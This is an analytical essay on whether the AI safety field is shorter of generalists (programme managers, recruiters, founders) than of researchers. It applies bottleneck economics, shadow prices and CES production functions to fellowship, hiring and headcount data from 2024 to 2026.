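# Researchers and Generalists in AI Safety: Which Are Scarcer, and Which Add More at the Margin

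## The claim that AI safety lacks generalists more than researchers

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its technical work includes studying what goes on inside AI models, testing them for deception and dangerous abilities, and looking for ways to keep control of systems that may not share their makers' aims. Its policy work concerns what governments and AI companies should do about the risks. People in the field work at small nonprofits, think tanks, universities, a few government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and on the safety teams of AI companies. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) that the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025.

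Growth on that scale creates a lot of work besides research, such as finding candidates, running training programmes, managing researchers, making grants and starting new organisations. In 2025 and 2026 several people who do this work began to argue that the field was now shorter of people like them than of researchers. Some also argued that many people in research or policy jobs would achieve more outside those jobs. The two claims are easy to confuse, but the April 2026 post at the centre of the debate makes only the claim about shortage.

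### Two kinds of worker

A researcher here is someone whose main output is technical or policy research on AI risk. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, collects accounts of how several people came to their jobs. The people it covers include Neel Nanda, who was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind; Gabriel Wu, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them) as a member of OpenAI's technical staff; and Adam Kaufman, who had a technical post at Redwood Research, a nonprofit. In policy, the equivalent is a research job at a think tank such as GovAI or RAND.

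Generalists do non-research work across several functions. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes some typical jobs. A chief of staff takes over part of an executive's work, which can range from managing the inbox to running a whole hiring round. A programme manager designs a training course or conference, sets the criteria for its success and runs it. A recruiting lead keeps track of who in the field could do which jobs and tries to recruit them. Matt Handzel, one of the people profiled in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation, and spent the largest share of the time writing job descriptions, building the hiring system and contacting possible candidates.

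*A generalist thinks in terms of problems* (2026) defends a different definition of a generalist, as anyone who looks for the most important problem and learns whatever skills are needed to solve it. A technical researcher can be a generalist in that sense. Employers may well want this disposition, but nobody can count vacancies for it, so the comparison with researchers has to use the job-based definition.

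Even under that definition, some roles are hard to classify. Research managers plan and supervise research projects without doing the research, and 80,000 Hours groups them with programme managers. Founders are harder to place. Marius Hobbhahn worked out a research agenda on deceptive AI during a training programme, then started Apollo Research and became its chief executive, so he could count as either a researcher or a generalist. The choice matters because people who say that generalists are scarce usually count founders of research organisations as generalists.

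Fieldbuilding is a narrower term than generalist work, though writers often use the two interchangeably. It means bringing people into AI safety, training them, or building what they need, such as courses, student groups, conferences and shared offices. Coefficient Giving calls it capacity-building. Someone who manages a training programme is both a fieldbuilder and a generalist, while the operations director of a nonprofit that tests AI models is a generalist but not usually a fieldbuilder. An argument for more fieldbuilders is therefore not necessarily an argument for more operations directors.

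### The usual way in

Most AI safety training leads to research, mainly through fellowships, which are selective programmes, usually some months long, that prepare people for work in the field. The nonprofit MATS runs one of the leading fellowships. MATS says its next round will last twelve weeks from January 2027 and provide housing, a stipend of $6,400 a month, a computing budget, and mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from nonprofits. AI companies also run fellowships, including one that OpenAI scheduled to begin in September 2026.

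A would-be researcher typically starts with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, which teaches the basic arguments about AI risk. The next steps are ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering, and SPAR, a remote programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers on a project. The person then applies to a fellowship such as MATS, and after that for a job as a junior researcher. Few people need to take every step, and the order can vary, but each stage gives the next programme or employer something to judge the applicant by.

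The research route is easy to see, but it is less clear how many people complete it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that fellowships seem to be the default way for researchers to enter the field, but that little is known about what share of technical fellows go on to build careers in it. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but MATS is prestigious and may well place its alumni better than most programs do.

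### The April 2026 argument

On 13 April 2026, Neav Topaz, Agustín Covarrubias, Alexandra Bates and Parv Mahajan published *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people in the field debate. The post came from two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation. Kairos, which Topaz co-founded and co-directs, runs SPAR and supports university groups. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley that hosts safety organisations and runs fellowships.

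According to the post, senior people across the field consistently said that the hardest roles to fill were not research roles. The post lists operators, fieldbuilders, programme and people managers, grantmakers, recruiters, technical and non-technical founders, communications professionals who can handle policy and research, chiefs of staff, and senior operations people who also know a domain such as cybersecurity. Its summary groups most of these under the word "generalist", but a shortage of founders could differ in size and cause from a shortage of recruiters, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

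Topaz and her co-authors say that a non-research vacancy often yields a handful of suitable people or none, even though such jobs attract hundreds of applicants. They divide operations work into two kinds. Hard ops are specialist support functions such as finance, law and human resources, which an experienced professional from outside the field can usually do. Soft ops are roles such as programme or talent management, which require judgement about the field itself, including which opportunities are worth pursuing. According to the authors, soft ops require general competence, commitment to the mission and "context", the field's word for a working knowledge of its problems, organisations and priorities, and most applicants do not meet this standard.

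Many people are trying to enter the field, and the paper attributes the shortage of generalists to how they get in. Fellowships overwhelmingly prepare people for research, which leads newcomers to think that research is the way to join. For 2026, the paper estimates roughly seven or eight fellowship places in research for each place in other work. People who want to do other work typically run a strong university group and hope that a fieldbuilding organisation hires them straight from it, with no steps in between and no clear progression afterwards.

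The difficulty of getting credentials makes the shortage of generalists worse. A fellowship gives a young researcher a track record, but organisations are unwilling to try out a junior person in a critical operational job, so junior generalists never build one. A few years ago they could get round this by starting a project, because the field was nearly empty. The authors think this has become harder as established organisations and networks have filled the space, though they are not sure the change is bad on balance. They also say nobody has built a system for matching people to posts. Introductions come through friends and former colleagues, so promising candidates outside those circles go unnoticed.

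All this shows how a shortage could arise and persist, but it does not measure the shortage, and there are other possible causes. 80,000 Hours notes that the median technical job pays more than the median fieldbuilding job, and that fieldbuilding offers weaker career capital outside AI safety. One expert told the organisation that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates are interested. If pay and prestige are the main causes, a new training programme would help less than the April paper predicts.

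They see the need as urgent partly because they expect philanthropic funding for AI safety to grow a great deal within two or three years, and they fear it will sit unused if too few people can turn it into projects. They also believe the field now has more good technical and policy ideas ready to carry out than it has the coordination and political will to act on. They think additional researchers bring smaller returns, especially outside the top tenth of research talent, and that AI may take over safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. Because they expect demands on the field to change quickly, they would rather train people who can plan and execute many kinds of projects than people with one narrow technical skill. They think the argument holds even if timelines are short, because in their experience motivated junior people learn these jobs fairly fast.

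The authors say they are "fairly confident", based on two years of running training programmes, their own experience of hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. This puts them in a good position to see which vacancies stay open, but they do not name the organisations whose hiring they describe, so readers cannot check how typical the cases are. They also have an interest in the diagnosis, because they used the post to announce the Generator Residency, their new programme for training generalists. Kairos also runs SPAR, though, and could as easily have benefited from saying that the field needs more researchers, which partly offsets this concern.

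### What the authors decline to claim

Towards the end of the post, the authors address an imagined reader who doubts that research talent is less important than generalist talent. They reply that generalists are currently the binding constraint, roughly the input whose shortage holds back the rest, for a field trying to turn money and ideas into results, but say they are "deliberately not making a strong comparative claim" about the impact of the two groups.

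This is a real concession, because the authors do not say that a capable researcher should retrain as a programme manager, though the title alone might suggest it. Still, their reply makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that generalists are harder to find, which employers can observe. The second is that this shortage limits what the whole field achieves, which nobody observes directly and which the authors attribute to their own "models" of the field. For example, an office may spend a year looking for someone to run its events and manage tolerably well in the meantime.

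The rest of the post also goes further than the disclaimer. The statement that additional researchers bring smaller returns is a claim about impact, but the post doesn't specify whether those returns are smaller than before or smaller than the returns from generalists. Only the second reading supports a comparison between the two groups.

Others had already made related arguments, and some compared impact. In 2025 Christopher Clay argued that entry programmes select so heavily for research skill that many people now doing advocacy or running organisations are relying on their second-best talent. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS and declared the conflict of interest, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives founders and fieldbuilders too little status and support relative to researchers. Bergal went furthest, arguing in March 2026 that many of the marginal hires at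 the larger technical and policy organisations (roughly, those who only just get the job) could found or help build capacity-building organisations, and would have more impact if they did. Bergal also admitted having no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work.

The people making this claim have ties to one another. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds MATS, Constellation and 80,000 Hours, and both Bergal and Topaz commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours guide to fieldbuilding. Later in 2026, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving. People who read applications and interview candidates know things that outsiders don't, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

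People who hire in the field also disagree about the diagnosis. At the end of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers able to supervise junior ones. Both diagnoses could be right, since the field could have too few research supervisors and managers but too many beginners, but this makes "researchers" too broad a category to compare with generalists. The situation is also changing. Kairos reported after its April post that more people had begun to leave research for generalist work, and MATS opened its first track for founders and fieldbuilders in the autumn.

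Even if generalists are in short supply, advice about who should do what depends on several unanswered questions. How many suitable people apply for generalist posts, compared with research posts of similar seniority? Could professionals from outside the field fill them, or researchers who switch? How much would one more researcher of the kind available to hire add now, and how much would one more generalist add through the work of other people? If large sums of money do arrive, will spending be held up by a lack of managers, or by a lack of mentors, ideas and political will? And when one person has two offers, who takes the job that person turns down?

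## Why a bottleneck is not the same as greater importance

The claim that AI safety is short of generalists can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

1. **Total importance:** generalists as a group matter more to the field's results than researchers as a group.
2. **Marginal impact:** one more generalist would add more than one more researcher.
3. **Difficulty of hiring:** employers find generalist posts harder to fill than research posts.
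4. **Binding constraint:** the shortage of generalists is what currently limits the field's output, so more generalists would raise it and more researchers would not.

Career advice and grantmaking depend mostly on marginal impact, because nobody is deciding whether the field should have researchers at all. Employers, however, can observe how hard it is to hire. People who argue for more generalists tend to infer from vacancies that generalists are the binding constraint, and then that one more generalist would do more good than one more researcher. The second inference is sound if "binding constraint" has its strict meaning, but the first is much weaker.

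### When every project needs both

Suppose each AI safety project needs four researchers and one generalist, and neither can do the other's job. If the field has 400 researchers and 80 generalists, it has enough researchers for 100 projects but only enough generalists for 80, so 80 projects run and 80 researchers have nothing to do. With R researchers and G generalists, the number of projects is the smaller of R/4 and G.

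One more generalist makes an 81st project possible, because four idle researchers can staff it, while one more researcher would join the idle ones. In economics, an input's marginal product is the change in output from adding one more unit of it while holding the other inputs fixed. Here the marginal product of a generalist is one project and that of a researcher is zero. Generalists are the binding constraint in the strict sense, so one more generalist adds more than one more researcher.

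This stays true for exactly 20 hires. Once the field has 100 generalists, all 400 researchers are busy. After that, adding only a generalist or only a researcher has no effect, because the new hire would have no one to work with. Someone who then became a generalist, following advice that was correct 20 hires earlier, would add nothing.

Losing anyone already in the field, however, has become damaging. If a generalist leaves, a project stops, and if a researcher leaves, a team is one person short. A manager could truthfully say that the current staff are extremely valuable and still see no point in recruiting. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) warned against treating organisations' survey answers about how much they value recent hires as proof that hiring should be the top priority. It argued that a hiring round brings large costs, delays and risks, so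 hiring someone new can have a lower net benefit than keeping someone already there.

In the example, the field would complete no projects without either researchers or generalists. If a group's importance is measured by the output that would be lost without it, the two groups are equally important. A strict bottleneck claim therefore implies that one group adds more at the margin, but not that it matters more overall.

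### Shadow prices

The standard way to measure a bottleneck comes from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich invented it at the end of the 1930s to get the most output from a factory's existing resources. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Kantorovich and Tjalling Koopmans describes shadow prices as a useful by-product of the calculation. The plan has one for each resource and each product, as Koopmans's Nobel lecture explains, and in general each is a first derivative of the best achievable result. The shadow price of a resource is therefore the gain in output from having slightly more of it.

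In the example, a generalist has a shadow price of one project and a researcher has a shadow price of zero. The four researchers and one generalist who staff a project must together be worth one project, so if one price rises, the other must fall. If the field had 120 generalists and still had 400 researchers, generalists would be in surplus. Their shadow price would fall to zero, and a researcher's would rise to a quarter of a project.

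Multiplying a group's shadow price by its number of people is a bad way to measure its total importance. With 80 generalists, the generalists get credit for all 80 projects and the researchers get none. With 120 generalists, the researchers get credit for all 100 projects, even though each group does the same work on a project in both cases.

Shadow prices also apply only to small changes. Teaching notes from UNAM, Mexico's national university, describe the advice shadow prices give as "local", meaning that it correctly predicts the effect of a small change in a resource but can fail for a larger one. In the example, the shadow price is one project per generalist, but 50 more generalists would produce only 20 more projects.

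### Why a rare input may not be a binding one

Development economists have faced a similar problem in deciding what holds back a poor country's growth. Such a country usually lacks many things, including schools, savings, roads and reliable courts, and its government can't fix all of them. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes that governments first look for the most binding constraints. It treats each distortion as a constraint with a multiplier, defined as the direct gain in welfare from easing that constraint a little. The multiplier works like a shadow price and falls to zero when the constraint stops binding.

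They reject the rule of tackling the largest distortion first. They point out that a country might tax foreign borrowing heavily yet gain almost nothing from removing the tax if businesses have no investments they want to make. Similarly, the vacancy that an AI safety organisation finds hardest to fill may not be the one that limits its output most.

Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows that an input can be in short supply without being the constraint. Both countries had low savings and poorly educated workforces. In Brazil, savings and educated workers were in high demand. The real overnight interest rate had been over 30%, the country had borrowed from abroad about as much as it could, and the returns to schooling were close to the highest in Latin America. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in the region and the returns to schooling were below the regional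 average. When Salvadorans abroad began sending much more money home, domestic savings fell by nearly the same amount and total investment hardly changed. Hausmann and his co-authors concluded that El Salvador lacked profitable investments rather than savings, and that more education would mainly have lowered its returns.

The remittances are the most telling evidence here because they show what happened when more of the supposedly scarce input arrived. The equivalent test for AI safety would be whether organisations run more or better projects after they finally hire a good programme manager, which a count of unfilled posts wouldn't show.

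Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, apply the method to skills using four tests. If a lack of skilled people is the binding constraint, employers should pay a high premium for them, and growth should pick up when more of them become available. Firms should also make an effort to work around the shortage, and industries that need few skilled people should do better than those that need many.

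Low pay for generalists is weak evidence that AI safety has plenty of them. Under the pay test, the higher pay of technical jobs suggests that technical people are scarcer, but a worker's market price can differ greatly from the shadow price. AI companies compete for technical staff and push up their pay, whether or not AI safety has enough of them. Nonprofits also hesitate to raise pay for one kind of employee, because fairness may oblige them to raise everyone else's too.

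Santos and Hani also distinguish three reasons why employers can't get the skills they need. Too few people may have the skills, the people who have them may be in other jobs, or hiring may be too costly or risky. The best remedy for a shortage of generalists would depend on the reason. If few people could do the work, new training programmes would help. If many capable people were in research jobs, persuading some of them to move would be quicker. If organisations were afraid of making a bad hire, paid trials might do more than either.

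The diagnosis is still difficult. Development banks have used the method widely, but Mercer-Blackman complains in *Constraints to growth* that it seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost any issue can look like a major constraint in some context. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, concedes that the evidence rarely settles such questions, but thinks it can often cut a long list of possible causes to a much shorter one. Mercer-Blackman's complaint applies with some force to AI safety, where a recruiter, a grantmaker and a research director could each sincerely argue that their own shortage matters most. The case for generalists therefore has to compare their shortage with the other possible bottlenecks, rather than only list what would go better with more generalists.

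A role can also be a binding constraint without being hard to fill. If every organisation needed a programme manager but funders refused to pay for one, organisations wouldn't advertise the post. There would be no hard-to-fill vacancies, yet the lack of programme managers would still limit what every organisation could do.

### What the April disclaimer leaves open

Topaz and her co-authors called generalists the binding constraint in April 2026 but declined to make a strong comparative claim about impact. If they meant "binding constraint" strictly, they made a strong claim about the margin anyway, because the term then implies that one more generalist adds something and one more researcher adds nothing. They could still consistently decline to say that generalists matter more in total. It also wouldn't follow that any particular researcher should switch, since the simple model treats all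 researchers as identical and real ones vary enormously.

They probably meant "bottleneck" in a looser sense. They wrote that additional researchers bring smaller returns, which implies that researchers still bring some, and they called generalists the "tighter" bottleneck, which suggests there are others. People in this community have long used the word this way. In 2018, 80,000 Hours said that shortages of machine-learning researchers, operations staff, strategy researchers and people suited to influential government jobs all highly constrained work on AI. It treated bottlenecks as a matter of degree, and also recommended naming the specific skills in short supply instead of talking about "talent" in general.

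The disclaimer doesn't quite hold even under the looser meaning. Hausmann and his co-authors rank constraints by how much would be gained from easing each one slightly. If "tighter" means higher in that ranking, and the unit is one person, then calling generalists the tighter bottleneck means that one more generalist adds more than one more researcher. The difference need not be large, so the word "strong" in the disclaimer may be partly justified.

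The disclaimer is fully consistent only if "binding constraint" just means that generalists are harder to recruit, but the post claims more than that.

### When researchers can do some of the generalists' work

Real projects rarely need people in exact proportions. A research team without an operations person can book its own flights and run its own hiring round, though it will get less research done. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one kind of worker can stand in for another. An elasticity of zero means the proportions are fixed.

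Economists often model partial substitution with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, production function. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in a 1961 paper whose history Biddle (2020) tells in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. The elasticity in this function can take any positive value, but it stays the same whatever the mix of workers. For researchers and generalists, output Y would be:

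Y = [aR^ρ + (1−a)G^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on researchers, and ρ (rho) determines the elasticity through σ = 1/(1−ρ). Differentiating Y gives the two marginal products. One more researcher adds aR^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ), and one more generalist adds (1−a)G^(ρ−1)Y^(1−ρ). Dividing the second by the first cancels the terms in Y and leaves the ratio of a generalist's marginal product to a researcher's:

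((1−a)/a) × (R/G)^(1/σ)

Suppose a is 0.8. With equal numbers of researchers and generalists, the ratio would be 0.2/0.8, so one more researcher would add four times as much as one more generalist. This advantage shrinks and may reverse as the number of researchers per generalist rises, at a rate that depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers per generalist quadruples the ratio in generalists' favour. At an elasticity of 1 it doubles the ratio, and at 2 it raises it by about 41%.

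| Elasticity σ | Generalist's marginal product divided by researcher's, with ten researchers per generalist | Researchers per generalist at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 16 |

With ten researchers for every generalist, one more generalist could add 25 times as much as one more researcher or about a fifth less, depending entirely on how well researchers can cover for missing generalists. The 0.8 and the three elasticities are illustrative, not estimates for AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that in many cases the only sources on the field's workforce were outdated or unreliable, so there is little to base an estimate on. The ten-to-one ratio is at least plausible, as the April authors count a few hundred people in non-research work and a few thousand researchers. But the table shows why that imbalance can't prove their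 case by itself. A field could have ten researchers per generalist because it neglects generalists or because it doesn't need many.

The elasticity surely varies between kinds of work. It is probably low for a fellowship, which can't open without somebody to choose the participants, find housing and keep the mentors to their commitments. It may be higher for a three-person research group that needs a few hours of administration a week. The elasticity probably also rises with time. A team that loses its programme manager a week before a conference has few options, but over two years it could buy in services, merge with a larger organisation or plan fewer events. A shortage can therefore be severe at first and matter much less later, even if nobody fills the post.

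σ measures the kind of substitution that happens when a researcher covers some operations work while still employed as a researcher. If the researcher leaves to become a full-time programme manager, R falls by one and G rises by one instead. It might be the case that covering operations work is very inefficient even though changing roles is quite easy.

The CES model can also show a larger gap between marginal impact and total importance than fixed proportions can. If the elasticity is 2, a stays at 0.8 and there are 20 researchers per generalist, one more generalist adds about 12% more than one more researcher does. Losing every generalist would reduce output by about a tenth, while losing every researcher would reduce it by more than 99%. The next hire should therefore be a generalist if the two cost the same, even though researchers matter far more in total.

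### Gain per person and gain per dollar

Generalists and researchers may well not cost the same, and the difficulty of finding generalists can count against hiring them by raising their cost. Suppose one more researcher costs $100,000 to find and employ and adds one unit of output, while one more generalist costs $500,000 and adds three. A funder with $500,000 could get five units by paying for researchers or three by paying for a generalist. The funder should therefore spend the next dollar on researchers, even though one generalist adds more than one researcher.

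The comparison has to include salary and management time as well as the cost of the search. Suppose finding a researcher costs $20,000, finding a generalist costs $100,000, and each is then paid $150,000 for the year. The generalist costs five times as much to find but only about 1.5 times as much in total ($250,000 against $170,000). If the generalist adds three times as much value, the employer gains about twice as much per dollar by hiring the generalist. With these figures, finding the generalist would have to cost $360,000 before the two hires added the same value per dollar. So the difficulty of finding generalists favours researchers only if the extra search cost is large compared with the other costs of the hire.

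Hiring one more person can cost more than their salary, because an organisation that raises pay to attract them may have to raise it for everyone who does similar work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. The raises for the existing ten add up to one salary at the old rate, so the new person effectively costs about double. Higher pay also won't attract some candidates, because other things matter more to them. In that case, even a generous funder can't hire more generalists quickly, however high their shadow price.

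The shadow price connects the two measures. Tovey (2020) explains in *Linear Optimization and Duality* that it is what a planner would be willing to pay for one more unit of a resource, and that the planner can compare it with the market price. A high shadow price is a reason to hire only if it exceeds the cost of hiring. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns against counting the same cost twice. If a planner has already deducted salaries when valuing a project, the shadow price of a generalist is net of salary, and the planner should compare it only with the remaining costs, such as the search.

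Unequal marginal products may not mean that anything has gone wrong. If generalists cost five times as much as researchers, a funder who spends money as well as possible will keep hiring researchers until one more researcher adds only a fifth as much as one more generalist. At that point, an extra dollar adds the same amount in either use. Anyone who compared the two per person would see a fivefold advantage for generalists and might think the field was neglecting them. If the advantage were only threefold, the funder would already have spent too much on generalists.

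Training programmes complicate this because they can change the cost. A residency for generalists may turn people whom no employer would have considered into people whom several would hire. The relevant cost is then that of each additional capable generalist the programme produces, which could be much lower than the cost of finding one by advertising. If searching is expensive, it may make sense to shift money from searching to training.

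The cost of finding a good programme manager might put off a funder, but it is no reason for someone who would be good at the job to decline it. For a person choosing between two jobs, the more natural measure is gain per person, adjusted for who would otherwise have taken the job. A funder could therefore be right to put the next grant into research while a particular researcher would be right to leave research.

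Bottlenecks also change over time. An employer with a vacancy cares about who is scarce this year, but somebody building skills for a career needs to know who will be scarce over the next five to twenty years, the horizon 80,000 Hours suggested for such choices in 2018. By then it had already seen posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart. The Dominican Republic went through something comparable on a larger scale. Hausmann and colleagues describe how its economy grew very fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. They argue that growth itself had made other constraints, such as weak institutions, matter more than they did when the economy was small.

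## What hiring evidence shows about scarcity

Most of the evidence that generalists are scarce comes from people who try to hire them. They describe how many suitable candidates apply, how many places training programmes offer, and how many people already do each kind of work. Only the number of suitable candidates is direct evidence of how hard a post is to fill, since training places and existing staff may be few because demand is low.

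### Applicants

Topaz and her co-authors report a handful (between zero and five) of suitable applicants for non-research vacancies, compared with dozens for research vacancies. They don't say how many hiring rounds this covers.

The comparison mainly covers research jobs at technical nonprofits, policy nonprofits and think tanks, and non-research jobs that require more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides. It leaves out most hard ops jobs, such as accountant. The figures therefore probably describe the non-research jobs that are hardest to fill, and the average non-research job may attract more suitable people.

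An applicant for one of these posts needed commitment, context and general competence, and requiring all three greatly reduces the number who qualify. If 300 people apply and one in five meets each requirement, independently of the others, only two or three would meet all three. Dropping one requirement would raise that to about twelve. The paper doesn't define a qualified researcher, so part of the gap could exist because employers ask for more things at once from generalists.

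Research programmes have a similar problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek's 2026 review of writing on hiring in the field, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many leave places unfilled. A fellowship that does both is much like an employer who receives hundreds of applications for a programme manager's job and hires nobody. If the unfilled job is evidence of a shortage of generalists, then the fellowship's unfilled places are evidence of a shortage of researchers.

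Employers also disagree about how many people apply. In 2026, two people trying to enter AI safety as generalists interviewed senior staff at organisations in the field. Several of those staff said that open hiring rounds for generalists had drawn few applications of any kind. Other openings are clearly popular. The Generator Residency, whose organisers wrote the April piece, drew about 1,500 applications for 15 to 30 places.

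### Training places

An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will go through research fellowships in 2026, according to an April estimate, compared with about 300 in non-research programmes. The research figure is a projection from public and private information, partly extrapolated from data that ends in late 2024. It covers 20 programmes, including some that prepare people for policy research. It may count some people twice, because a newcomer can do SPAR and MATS in the same year, and some people move between fellowships for more than a year.

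The figure of 300 is less useful than it looks, because few of those people are training to be generalists. It covers seven programmes:

| Programme | What it prepares people for |
|---|---|
| Tarbell | Journalism about AI |
| Horizon | US policy and politics |
| Talos | EU policy and politics |
| Frame | Communications about AI |
| Catalyze Impact | Founding AI safety organisations |
| Seldon Lab | Founding companies that make society more resilient to AI |
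| Pathfinder | Running university AI safety groups |

None of these mainly trains programme managers, recruiters or chiefs of staff. Pathfinder comes closest, but the April paper reports that the vast majority of its fellows intend to become researchers. The paper estimates that Pathfinder and a few fieldbuilding places at Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, together lead to only five to ten fieldbuilding hires a year. If "generalist" means someone who does non-research work across functions, the imbalance in training is therefore larger than 2,000 against 300 suggests.

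The number of non-research programmes has grown since April, but the new ones don't all train generalists either. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two that came out of the Generator Residency. One is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the other helps technical people move into policy.

Showing a shortage requires comparing the number of trainees with the number of jobs. One of the two career-changers who interviewed employers also kept a log of vacancies. Between 12 August and 17 September 2025, four job boards listed 25 AI safety jobs that called for this person's skills in operations and organisation-building, a rate of about 250 a year. Five to ten trained fieldbuilders could fill only a small share of these, although some of the jobs may not require AI safety experience, and many of the people who fill them will have learned the work elsewhere.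 There is no equivalent log for research jobs, so this evidence can't show whether research trainees face better or worse odds.

### Headcounts

The ratio of about ten to one in the CES example comes from the April estimates of a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists, but independent counts suggest a smaller field.

The most detailed public count of full-time AI safety staff dates from September 2025. Its author listed organisations, visited their websites and estimated the number at each. The total was about 1,100, with 620 people at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones. These groups don't correspond to researchers and generalists. The non-technical group includes policy researchers at GovAI, while the technical group includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, both of which mainly support other people's research.

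Several readers found undercounts and overcounts in the list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the method misses many groups in China and academics who work on safety without using the label. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

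The 2025 count also has far fewer people at the big AI companies than a newer estimate. When those companies declined to give their own figures, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the London firm Glass.ai to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of Olson's March 2026 column, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff. It estimated 119 at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 count. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still said the estimates were too low.

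Replacing the 2025 figures for those companies with Glass.ai's would raise the field's total to about 1,400, still well short of a few thousand researchers. If 300 of the 1,400 were generalists, there would be slightly fewer than four other people per generalist, including some advocates or administrators. In the CES example with an elasticity of 1, the two kinds of hire are equally valuable at four researchers per generalist. Whether the ratio is four to one or ten to one could therefore determine which kind of person adds more.

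The April figure may come from a broader count. A few thousand researchers is plausible if the total includes academics who spend part of their time on safety and everyone at an AI company whose work makes models safer. But then the count of generalists should be equally broad, and include the people who manage those academics' grants and run those companies' safety programmes. Nobody seems to have published a count of the field's workers by role rather than by employer.

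### Seniority and size

MATS has twice interviewed employers about whom they need, and the answers depend a lot on the size of the organisation and the seniority of the post. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and policy experts. They sorted the people whom technical organisations might hire into three types:

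- **Connectors** link theory with experiments and come up with new lines of research.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and learn from the results, often on someone else's research agenda.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers, but do their best work as managers and communicators.

The Amplifier is the closest of the three to a generalist, though the type is narrower, because many recruiters and operations managers couldn't do research. Employers ranked the types differently:

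| Kind of employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a large AI company | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisation with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisation with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The smallest organisations usually had little money, and their founders could do the managing themselves. Organisations developed a strong need for Amplifiers as they approached about 20 people. This suggests the field's demand for generalists can rise sharply when many young organisations grow at once, even if the supply stays the same.

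In 2024, yams and colleagues thought that both Amplifiers and Iterators were in short supply. Too few Amplifiers were arriving from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management. Demand for Iterators was so high that the field seemed to be training too few of them. The clearest surplus was of another type of researcher, inexperienced Connectors, who applied to programmes such as MATS in large numbers although few organisations wanted to hire them.

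When MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, the main complaint had become the lack of senior researchers. John Teichman, who did all 23 interviews, concluded that each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising beginners, even when there is money to pay them. This could explain why employers still feel short of researchers when research posts can attract dozens of good applicants. Most of the applicants are junior, and employers lack people to supervise them.

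MATS also found growing demand for Amplifiers, especially in policy, to manage projects across several organisations and turn technical findings into action. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, although few had wanted them in 2024. When a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, a member of the MATS team replied that the team hadn't formally checked. Teichman describes the findings as a synthesis of impressions, and they rest on fewer interviews about policy than about technical work. MATS ran both studies to learn how to prepare people for jobs, so it had a practical reason to get the answer right, but the first people it could ask were employers it already knew.

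Other reports also suggest that experienced researchers are hard to find. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was offering up to $503,000 a year in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow to many times its 35 staff but couldn't find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview. Barnes described a lack of researchers as the biggest limit on AI safety research. This is stronger evidence than most complaints about hiring because METR has evidently tried offering high pay, though it has to compete with AI companies for the same people.

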